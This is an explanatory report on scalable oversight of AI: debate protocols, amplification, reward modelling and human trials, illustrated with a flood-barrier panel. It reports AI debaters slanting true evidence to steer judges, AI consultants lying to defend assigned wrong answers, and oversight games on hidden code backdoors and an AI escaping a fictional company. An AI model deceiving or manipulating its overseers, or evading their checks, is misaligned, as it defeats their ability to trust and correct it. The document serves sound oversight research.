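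One solution is to make Alice write out her entire argument, as in cross-examination. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, under such rules, the debater with the correct answer can expect a higher payoff even when its computing time is limited. The drawback is that the written argument can be long. For example, an AI system that wrote software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

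Prover–estimator debate avoids this by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and so on until a human judges the last one. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more if the error is large. In each round before the last, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims.

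Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false and says the main claim is false. Whichever estimate Alice disputes, that subclaim is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to one point. She gets almost no reward, and Bob wins without having found the flaw.

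An honest Alice can also lose this way. If her claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, Bob can make it look false by casting a little doubt on each, even when they are all true. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts affect the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance.

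Stability depends partly on what the argument is about. If the barrier has nine gates and the city floods unless all nine close, the argument that the barrier is safe has a ρ of 9. If any six gates are enough and Alice shows that all nine work, her conclusion would be wrong only if at least four failed, so ρ falls to 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. The spare gates that engineers add for safety also make the argument easier to check.

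When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could leave the public without an answer when one wrong step can ruin the argument, as in many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write the mathematical parts in Lean, for a computer to check, and use the protocol for less exact claims.

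The guarantee has other limits. In the proof, the computation Bob needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims, and dividing a claim into ten parts multiplies it by about a billion. An updated version from July 2026 corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. Most importantly for the flood panel, the result holds on average over many questions, so it shows that honesty is rewarded in training but not that the verdict on any particular barrier is correct.

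### What the papers of autumn 2026 change

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for each individual question. Its protocol is simpler but handles the same class of stable arguments. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random to debate further.

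In their example, Alice claims that most published papers support some statistical assumption, and says that two thirds of them do. If in fact no majority does, a paper picked at random from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of being one that doesn't belong there. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob can object. He doesn't need to know which paper is bad, only how the conclusion depends on the papers, which tells him how likely he should be to pick each one. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover–estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

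The human judges have more to do, however. A single debate is guaranteed only a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of catching a false claim, where *d* is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. To be 95% sure of catching a false claim, the panel might have to judge about 190 leaf questions, each from a separate debate. That is still far fewer than the almost one million leaf questions it would face if it checked everything across three levels of 99 papers or subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn people's judgments is to ask them. Cross-examination therefore keeps the reading short only if the opponent can find the error.

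The judges also have to be extremely reliable, because the protocol treats one wrong leaf answer as proof that Alice lied. If the panel wrongly ruled against her on 1% of leaf questions, and these mistakes were independent, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. A real panel would need rules that allow for mistakes, such as a second vote on any leaf question that would decide the outcome.

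A debater can still steer the judge with true claims, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) warns. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can show that it is by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked about the cause. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater slants each report too slightly for the opponent to challenge, and the hints add up over many rounds.

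As a partial remedy, the paper lets the opponent challenge a persistent drift across several rounds as well as a single large error. An unbiased debater with a true claim then still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shades its reports by more than a certain amount wins less than 1% of the time. The rule gives the judge more to check and addresses only this way of slipping hints into a debate. Such hints would matter to the flood panel if the same residents later had to decide who should pay for repairs, because they could be right that a gate is unsafe and still blame the wrong contractor.

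### When the last question needs an expert

All these protocols end with a question for a human, and a layperson can answer some of those questions as well as an expert. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI system proposes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to one piece of borrowed code. The first debater cites its documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version. The judge then only has to find out which version is installed. Someone who cannot program could probably do that, given directions to the right screen.

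People need no training to answer leaf questions of this kind, because anyone can inspect the record and apply the rule involved. In the port city, residents could check whether a table gives a gate's closing time as 40 seconds or 90, whether a column of figures adds up, or whether the design uses the depth reported in the survey.

A judge can answer some leaf questions by checking their logical form, without understanding all the words. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters disagree about a proof in an abstract branch of mathematics. They agree that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that there is only one such other object, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint. They disagree about whether the first object must therefore be unique. A judge who has never heard of a left adjoint can see that it must. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy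 about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. The judge also has to accept the agreed statements without understanding them, and would have little chance of noticing a mistake in them that both debaters missed.

Debate gives a lay judge little help when the remaining disagreement is about a judgment that experts cannot turn into explicit rules. Suppose Alice bases her estimate of erosion under the barrier on tests in a laboratory tank, and Bob says that the tank is too unlike the estuary. Residents can look up much of the relevant evidence, such as the size of the silt grains, the speed of the tides and the record of other barriers. But the debaters might agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the tank is similar enough. An engineer who has seen several such predictions succeed or fail has some basis for an answer, while a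 resident without that experience would mostly be guessing.

The debaters could try to teach the panel how to make the judgment, but they would have to convince it that their method is sound, which may be no easier. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and can defend that admission. The panel could then send that question to engineers and decide the rest itself. This would give experts a smaller role than an epistocrat wants, though perhaps a decisive one if most debates ended in such questions.

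How often a debate would end in a question that residents can answer depends less on how advanced the subject is than on what the debaters finally disagree about. Residents may be able to settle a dispute over a thousand pages of structural calculations by checking one sum, but judging a single crack in the concrete may take an engineer. The city could find out by holding debates about older barriers whose performance it already knows, and counting how many end in a question that residents answer as reliably as engineers do.

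## How amplification builds a hard judgment out of easy ones

In a debate, an opponent picks out the small question that matters, but amplification has no opponent, so somebody has to divide up the whole question. The underlying idea, called factored cognition, is that people or AI systems could do a large piece of thinking as many small pieces, each of which someone can finish without seeing the rest.

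Christiano and colleagues use this idea to train an AI assistant. In each cycle of iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the assistant answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the assistant to give the combined answer directly.

Amplification trains an assistant in cycles, each using the assistant as improved by the previous one. At first the assistant answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the assistant learns to copy those answers. The person can then delegate the easy questions and tackle slightly harder ones, which the assistant learns in turn. If all goes well, the assistant ends up answering roughly as an enormous team of copies of that person would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification, because the assistant learns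 to imitate a person who has the assistant's help.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The assistant learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the puzzles into easier ones, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real problems.

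The developer discards the smaller questions once training is over, and the finished assistant may reach its answers in a completely different way. As with debate, a flood panel that wanted to judge for itself would have to work through those smaller questions rather than just receive the assistant's answer.

### A tree for the flood barrier

Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might compare two transit systems by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, then splitting each of those again. The start of a similar tree for the barrier might look like this:

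- Will the barrier keep the water out?
  - How high could the water rise?
    - How many years of tide records does the forecast use?
    - How much sea-level rise does it allow for?
  - Will the gates close in time?
    - How much warning does the city get of a storm?
    - How long does the crew need to reach the gates and close them?
- What will it cost?
  - What did similar barriers cost?
  - What makes this one cheaper or dearer?
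- What harm will it do?
  - How much marsh will it drain?
  - Which streets will stay outside it?

The panel answers the questions at the bottom of the tree first and works up. If the city gets six hours' warning and the crew needs two, the gates should close in time. That conclusion would be wrong if storms usually flood the road to the gates, but this tree has no question about the road. At the top, the panel also has to weigh flood protection against its cost and its effect on the marsh, and the facts in the documents don't settle that tradeoff.

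### Helping people to judge finished work

In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate another AI system's work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start with a reward model, which learns from people's feedback how to score a system's work. Developers then train the system to get high scores. When its work becomes too complicated for people to judge alone, they get help from assistants trained in the same way on easier tasks.

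Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person rates the novel with this help, and the ratings train the system. The flood panel's job is closer to this than to iterated amplification, since the panel has to evaluate a design that already exists.

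The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. They think the assumption holds if the system must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. The panel therefore has reason to ask for an explanation along with any recommendation to approve the barrier.

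The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. Training rewards only what is scored, so if no assistant evaluates maintenance, the system might learn to design barriers that are strong, cheap and almost impossible to repair. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

### How small errors add up

If the panel splits its question into ten and each of those into ten, it has 100 leaf questions. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

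The panel can improve on this by putting each leaf question to three residents and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two residents are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 100 majority answers are right is then about 97%. If residents make mistakes 5% of the time, asking three residents helps a great deal, but the panel will still more likely than not get at least one majority answer wrong.

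| Error rate per answer | All 100 right, one answer each | All 100 right, majority of three, independent errors | All 100 right, majority of three, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 97% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 48% | 0.6% |

One wrong leaf does not always make the conclusion wrong, but somebody has to know which leaves matter. For example, a mistake about the area of marsh does not affect whether the gates will close, and a mistake about one gate matters less if there are spares.

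Asking several people the same question helps because people who make mistakes independently seldom make the same one. But if a chart has a misleading scale, three residents may all misread it, and asking 30 would not help. If half the errors are shared in this way and the error rate is 1%, taking the majority answer of three residents raises the chance of a flawless tree only from 37% to about 60%.

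AI assistants may share errors too, especially if they are copies of one model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two different models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on the same questions. The correlation between the errors of people and a model was 0.41. A person's answer was therefore a more useful check on a model than a second model's answer, even though people were no more accurate.

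People's answers can become less independent when they all read the same AI critique. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers working from one critique of a research paper gave it ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have drawn on the same good evidence in the critique, but they could equally have picked up the same mistake from it.

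Errors may also build up during training. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, answers at each harder level were slightly less accurate than those at the level below, because a correct answer depended on getting several easier ones right. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggest using several assistants together, or training some to look for errors.

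### Early trials with people

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could together judge the whole argument. One person read a film review and made a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. They supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second reader added quotations against it. At least four judges then rated each step without seeing the other steps. If their combined rating for any step was too low, the original claim counted as false.

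Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 25 for false claims and 24 for true ones. With the most favourable scoring rule, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the judges classified 69% of the claims correctly. They accepted only one of the false claims, but also only 10 of the true ones. The judges disagreed so much that other scoring rules brought the accuracy down to 55%, no better than the best result from judges who saw the claims without any evidence.

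Some errors came from the splitting itself. For example, quotations describing a film's activists as "kids" and "brats" were used to support the false claim that they were in high school. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In other cases, the smaller claims were all true but did not quite add up to the main one. Judges often missed the gap, and the second reader could not point it out because they could only supply quotations.

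*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported a more encouraging result using sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which an AI system knows more than ordinary people but does worse than experts, and test how well ordinary people do with the system's help. They then check those people's answers against the experts'.

Participants chatted with a language model while answering two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of its questions.

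| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best version of the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Each average comes from only four people. The researchers dropped a fifth participant from each task who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires people who need help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. When their combined vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest the form allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

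Some participants found it useful to split questions, though the experiment did not require it. They asked for facts and definitions before asking about the whole problem, or used a separate conversation to ask whether each possible answer was true. So people without specialist knowledge can split some questions themselves, at least when they can start from a list of possible answers.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

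We can learn little from either early trial about working with a much stronger model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On average, the model was right 69% of the time and groups of participants 50%. The researchers then took 191 questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered those on which its confidence was high, left the rest to people, and then combined all the answers.

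The effect depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from small numbers of questions, so their exact size means little. Splitting gave no improvement when participants had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, because the model produced smaller questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the system's behavior was suspicious.

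Shi and colleagues ran a larger trial, published in October 2026, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. In one version, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, and raters could edit what it had filled in. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it.

The help made raters slightly more accurate overall because they agreed with Gemini more often when it was right, but they did worse on the questions it got wrong. Out of every 1,000 questions, Gemini on its own got about 365 wrong. Raters without help answered about 132 of those 365 correctly, and raters with help only about 80. The comparison was observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. But the drop matters for oversight, where the most valuable human answers are the ones that correct the model.

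UK AISI asks whether people tend to ignore AI assistance or follow it slavishly. The raters in this trial seem to have leaned towards following it. The method may have encouraged this, because on questions about different cultures Gemini filled in 96% of the parts in advance, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Xu and colleagues had participants supply their own answers to the parts the model was unsure about, and found no such difference between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. A flood panel might therefore do better to answer the leaf questions before seeing the assistant's answers.

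AI help with research has not done much better. In one of two human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who followed an AI model's research guidance while judging its answers did no better than those who simply questioned the model. Experts thought much of the guidance was unhelpful, so better guidance might still work.

### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

Amplification is supposed to keep working as AI systems improve, because each assistant helps people supervise the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well such a chain would work. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to stop it, and rated the models with Elo scores. Under this system, which is also used in chess, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

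The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. They allowed intermediate models to supervise one another whenever this made success more likely.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
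| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success fell further as the gap between the overseer and the AI grew. Adding intermediate overseers can help by making each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time independently, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

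These were simple games between AI models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a panel of residents would do. But the results depended on how much each side gained from being more capable, and that may carry over. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. Residents do not become more capable every time a developer releases a new model, so they should prefer tasks like debate.

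### What splitting can lose

Experts often notice something about a whole design that they would not find by checking each part separately. An engineer might see that the repair crew, the spare parts and the backup generator all depend on the same coastal road, while separate questions about each could all get reassuring answers. Ought's film reviews had a milder version of this problem. One paragraph made a film sound good although no single sentence in it said so.

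Some of the pieces may also need expert judgment, as the dispute over the laboratory tank did in debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers.

The paper replies that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though it leaves open how often this is true. Christiano and colleagues go further for training, where they argue that splitting doesn't have to be efficient or complete as long as a person with several assistants does slightly better than one assistant alone. The assistant can learn from that improvement, and the next cycle can add another. The final answer also doesn't have to be a mechanical sum of the parts, since a last assistant can consider the whole question alongside the smaller answers.

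That reply is less helpful to a panel that votes only once. A slightly better judgment of the barrier may still be a bad one, and the panel may not get another cycle to improve it. If an assistant considers the whole design and sees a problem that the residents cannot, the residents must again decide whether to trust the assistant.

The coastal road is a more hopeful case. The panel had nobody who would think to ask whether the crew, the parts and the generator all depend on one road. Once somebody has noticed the pattern, the question is easy enough for any resident with a map to answer.

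### Who does the splitting

Asking a leaf question again can catch a wrong answer but not reveal that another question is missing, so whoever splits the problem may need more expertise than the people who answer the parts. Christiano and colleagues call the person in their method an expert. In Ought's trial, people who had read the whole review built the arguments, and in the two trials of 2026 an AI model did the splitting. Only the participants in the sandwiching experiment split questions for themselves, and they did it informally. There is therefore very little evidence on whether lay people can divide up a problem as large as the barrier.

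Residents could probably come up with some of the questions themselves. They know that they care about flooding, cost and their own streets, and some will know which roads flood first, but they are less likely to ask about scour. Engineers could write a standard list of questions about barriers, based on how earlier barriers failed, and leave the panel to answer them. This would give experts a good deal of influence over what the panel considers, but they would not vote.

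An AI assistant could also propose questions, and a second could look for gaps, as Leike and colleagues suggest. Recognising that a question matters is often easier than thinking of it. A resident might never have thought to ask who will repair the gates in 30 years, but can see at once why the city should know. The deception trials suggest that the original question should stay in front of the panel throughout, so that residents can notice when a long list of sensible smaller questions is no longer about it.

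## What happened when lay people judged AI debates

The first experiments on debate with human judges used short stories. Only the debaters could read the story, so the judge had to answer questions about it from what they said and the passages they quoted. This roughly models a panel that has no time to read several thousand pages about a flood barrier.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Each debater had one turn in one experiment and two in another. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that neither version made the judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates, again between people. Mester explains in *Arguing for the Truth?* that the 2023 study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues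 for an assigned answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues report that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, so on these questions persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

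### Judging code without knowing how to program

Anyone who reads the story can answer the questions, so the judges in these experiments lacked facts rather than ability. Researchers at New York University wanted a harder test and asked people who could not program to judge debates about code. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. The judges could also search the web.

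*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus. Across both pilots, the judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies.

The scores were high mainly because the AI systems lied badly. One program counts the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so it returns zero for "Hello world". A consultant assigned to defend the answer "one" claimed that the program applied an abstract, metaphorical test, and the judge recognized that this was false. Another consultant stated that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong answer if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through. On harder questions, even the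 honest debaters made too many mistakes.

The researchers dropped the project in that form. In their postmortem, they don't count the result against debate, because a single dishonest adviser has to be able to fool people before anyone can test whether an opponent helps. That seems right, and the difference between 16 and 19 means little with only 20 sessions of each kind.

The judges' use of the search engine may matter more for a flood panel. A dishonest debater could have invented false rules for the programming language, and a consistent set would have been hard to catch without looking something up. But the judges ran fewer than two searches per debate on average, and some searched for the name of a variable, not knowing that the programmer had made it up for that program. Lay judges may not know which facts to check, even when they are able to check them. One reader of the postmortem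 suggested asking both AI systems what to search for, which residents could easily do.

### People who already had an opinion

Judges often already have views about public questions, which they can't have about a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, such as whether vaccines and masks work. They judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as debater and consultant.

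Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Participants took part in about 13 sessions on average, so there were fewer independent judgments than sessions.

Accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream beliefs, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics. These figures are differences between the two methods, although the abstract can be read as saying that debate raised each group's accuracy by that much. They average about 10 points, which is the overall gap between debate (70.1%) and consultancy (60.0%), whereas debate raised accuracy by only about 7 points on average.

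The data are too weak to show that debate mainly helps people who already accept mainstream science. A test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on prior belief gave a *p*-value of 0.13, so chance could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. The two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. Most of the contrast came from consultancy, where people with mainstream beliefs did somewhat worse than sceptics, and that difference could also be chance.

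The published version adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the lower figure presumably comes from the climate claims.

Debate's advantage may come partly from showing judges conflicting evidence that they would otherwise have to think of themselves. Two AI models classified the arguments, and by their count debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with between 43% and 56% for single advisers.

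### Unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exoplanets, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They analysed responses from 507 people across five conditions, some of which included group discussion. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

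Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have developed aircraft able to fly at or above the speed of sound, or that they have not managed to do so reliably. The participant then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The participant then read a debate on the specific statements, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

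Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges in each condition to start out believing the false general statement. The volunteers were already fairly evenly divided, and where they were not, the researchers randomly removed some responses from the larger side. This balance let them see whether debate corrected wrong beliefs and whether it led people to abandon correct ones. Because of the balancing, the starting scores do not estimate how much the public knows.

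The table gives the results of the two recent experiments for people who judged alone.

| | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |

Of the 92 judges who saw a debate in the science experiment, 38 answered correctly before it and 53 after. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If debate had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Adjusting for the many tests the researchers ran raises that figure to 2.8%.

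The low starting score could explain some of the gain, because people who guessed both times would tend to move from 41% towards 50% without learning anything. But if everyone had been guessing, we would expect nine or ten of the 23 people who changed their minds to have moved from right to wrong, and only four did.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate but did not make judges more accurate. Of 80 judges, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the debate judges' confidence rose from 58 to 68. A city that chose between the two methods by how confident residents felt afterwards would therefore have picked consultancy.

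Most of the correction happened among people who began with the false general belief. Their right answers rose from 9 to 20 out of 45, still fewer than half, while the others' rose from 29 to 33 out of 47. The first group had more room to improve, and neither change is statistically significant on its own after the adjustment.

### Better than before, but better than guessing?

The scores show that debate improved this group's accuracy from 41.3%, but not that the judges became better than guessing. They were right in 53 of 92 cases. With two possible answers, random guessing would be right in 46 cases on average, and it would give a result at least as far from 46 as the judges' about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

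Two other groups in the experiment read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone. Right answers rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) answered correctly before the debate and 190 (58.6%) did after it. The interval for the second figure runs from about 53% to 64%, which is clearly better than guessing.

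These totals suggest that debate added about 10 points in this experiment. The better-known figure of 16 is the largest of three estimates of the same effect. Accuracy of 58.6% would fall short of the 65% that the port city required in the earlier example. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the city's questions would differ in difficulty and in the odds of guessing right, but they show that a statistically solid improvement can still leave judges short of a useful level of competence.

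The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. Chance could explain the difference between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. The changes in score differ more, by about 19 points. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would occur by chance around 3% of the time, before any adjustment for multiple tests. Debate probably did better, and the COVID-19 experiment is further evidence of this. But the debate group started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve.

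Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned to a related question. For example, someone who read the debate about the American ban might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. In this group of 89, 50.6% were right before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The researchers conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, because the final score was almost the same as when people answered the question they had read about. But that score was not significantly better than guessing either, and the difference between the two groups could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers.

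Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Accuracy was 61.3% across all answers and 74.0% among those given with a confidence of 75 or higher. At 85 or higher it was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of answers qualified. A flood panel might act on the questions its members feel sure about and send the rest for more work. It would first need to check that confidence predicts accuracy on its own questions, since confidence was a much weaker guide after a consultancy.

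The judges were also unusually attentive. The researchers recruited about 690 people through an online platform, paid those in the debate condition about £17 an hour on average, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. A city could set similar conditions for a small panel, but it could hardly do so for an electorate.

### What consultancy leaves out

Consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A real assistant normally gives the answer it considers right, so its advice is more useful than that of a consultant assigned a side. In the sandwiching experiment described earlier, people improved considerably just by talking to a language model.

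Claude Sonnet 4, a model weaker than the debaters, answered about 85% of the science questions correctly without reading any debate. On these questions, the lay judges would have been right much more often if they had copied a model's answer instead of reading 600 words of argument and deciding for themselves.

The case for debate is that it might still work when a model's own answer is wrong or dishonest. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by letting the AI choose which answer to defend, though the judges were weaker AI models, not people. When a single adviser chose its own answer, the judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opposing debater made them much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Whether a panel would benefit from that tradeoff depends on how often the AI is wrong, which is hard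 to estimate for a system that knows more than anyone who could check it.

### Missing facts and missing ability

Debaters may have facts that the judge lacks (an information gap) or reason better than the judge (an ability gap). In the story experiments, reading the story closes the information gap. Giving a resident the complete simulation of the barrier would not close the ability gap, because the resident still could not tell whether the simulation was any good.

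A debater can fill an information gap by quoting a fact, and the judge can then draw the conclusion. If a quotation shows that a character was on a train at noon, any judge can conclude that she was not at home. With an ability gap, the judge may have all the facts and still not see what they imply. The judge then depends on the debaters to break the reasoning into steps small enough to follow. According to the theory of debate, they will do this, but the story experiments hardly test it.

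Kenton and colleagues compared the two gaps directly, using AI models as judges on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate made the judge more accurate, though a judge that was given the text did better. On mathematics, logic, coding and general knowledge, which involved no hidden text, a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing compared with answering alone. The judges were models from 2024 and earlier, and the researchers suspect that training had prepared them to answer questions but not to weigh arguments. People may be better at weighing arguments, but the result is still a reason not to expect the 88% from the story experiments to carry over to engineering.

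The COVID-19 and science experiments had no hidden text, but their judges also mostly lacked facts. One science question was whether the consultancy McKinsey expects 2,000 to 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030, or only the first one. Anyone could look up the answer, but nobody could work it out by reasoning. Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. They acknowledge that their questions are simple in structure and that their results may not extend to problems with many steps of reasoning.

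That rule may help explain why their judges did so much worse than those in the story experiments, where a program typically checked every quotation against the text so that debaters could not invent evidence. In one of the science debates, one side said that Concorde had carried passengers at supersonic speed since 1976, and the other said that nobody had successfully built such an aircraft for commercial use. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had no way to test either claim. The debate had reached a very easy leaf question, but the rules kept the judge from answering it. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the subjects and the length of the debates, so this explanation is a guess. Even if it is wrong, a panel would have good reason to insist on access to the documents.

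Much of Brennan's evidence against voters concerns facts they lack, so debate could answer part of his argument by supplying those facts. It does less to answer an epistocrat who accepts that debate closes information gaps but says competence requires more, such as the engineers' ability to judge whether a laboratory tank resembles an estuary.

### Questions with an answer key

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers are already known, but scalable oversight is meant to help with questions that nobody can settle unaided.

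The honest debater has an advantage on a settled question because it can cite facts, such as the name of an aircraft and the year it entered service, that the dishonest debater has to explain away. A barrier of a new design would have no such record. Both debaters would be arguing from predictions, and a wrong prediction wouldn't contradict anything the judge remembers.

An experiment with two fixed answers also guarantees that one of them is right, so a judge can err only by choosing the other. In a debate about the barrier, both debaters might be wrong because neither has thought of the failure that will occur, and the verdict would look the same as a sound one. Accuracy figures from these experiments don't measure that risk.

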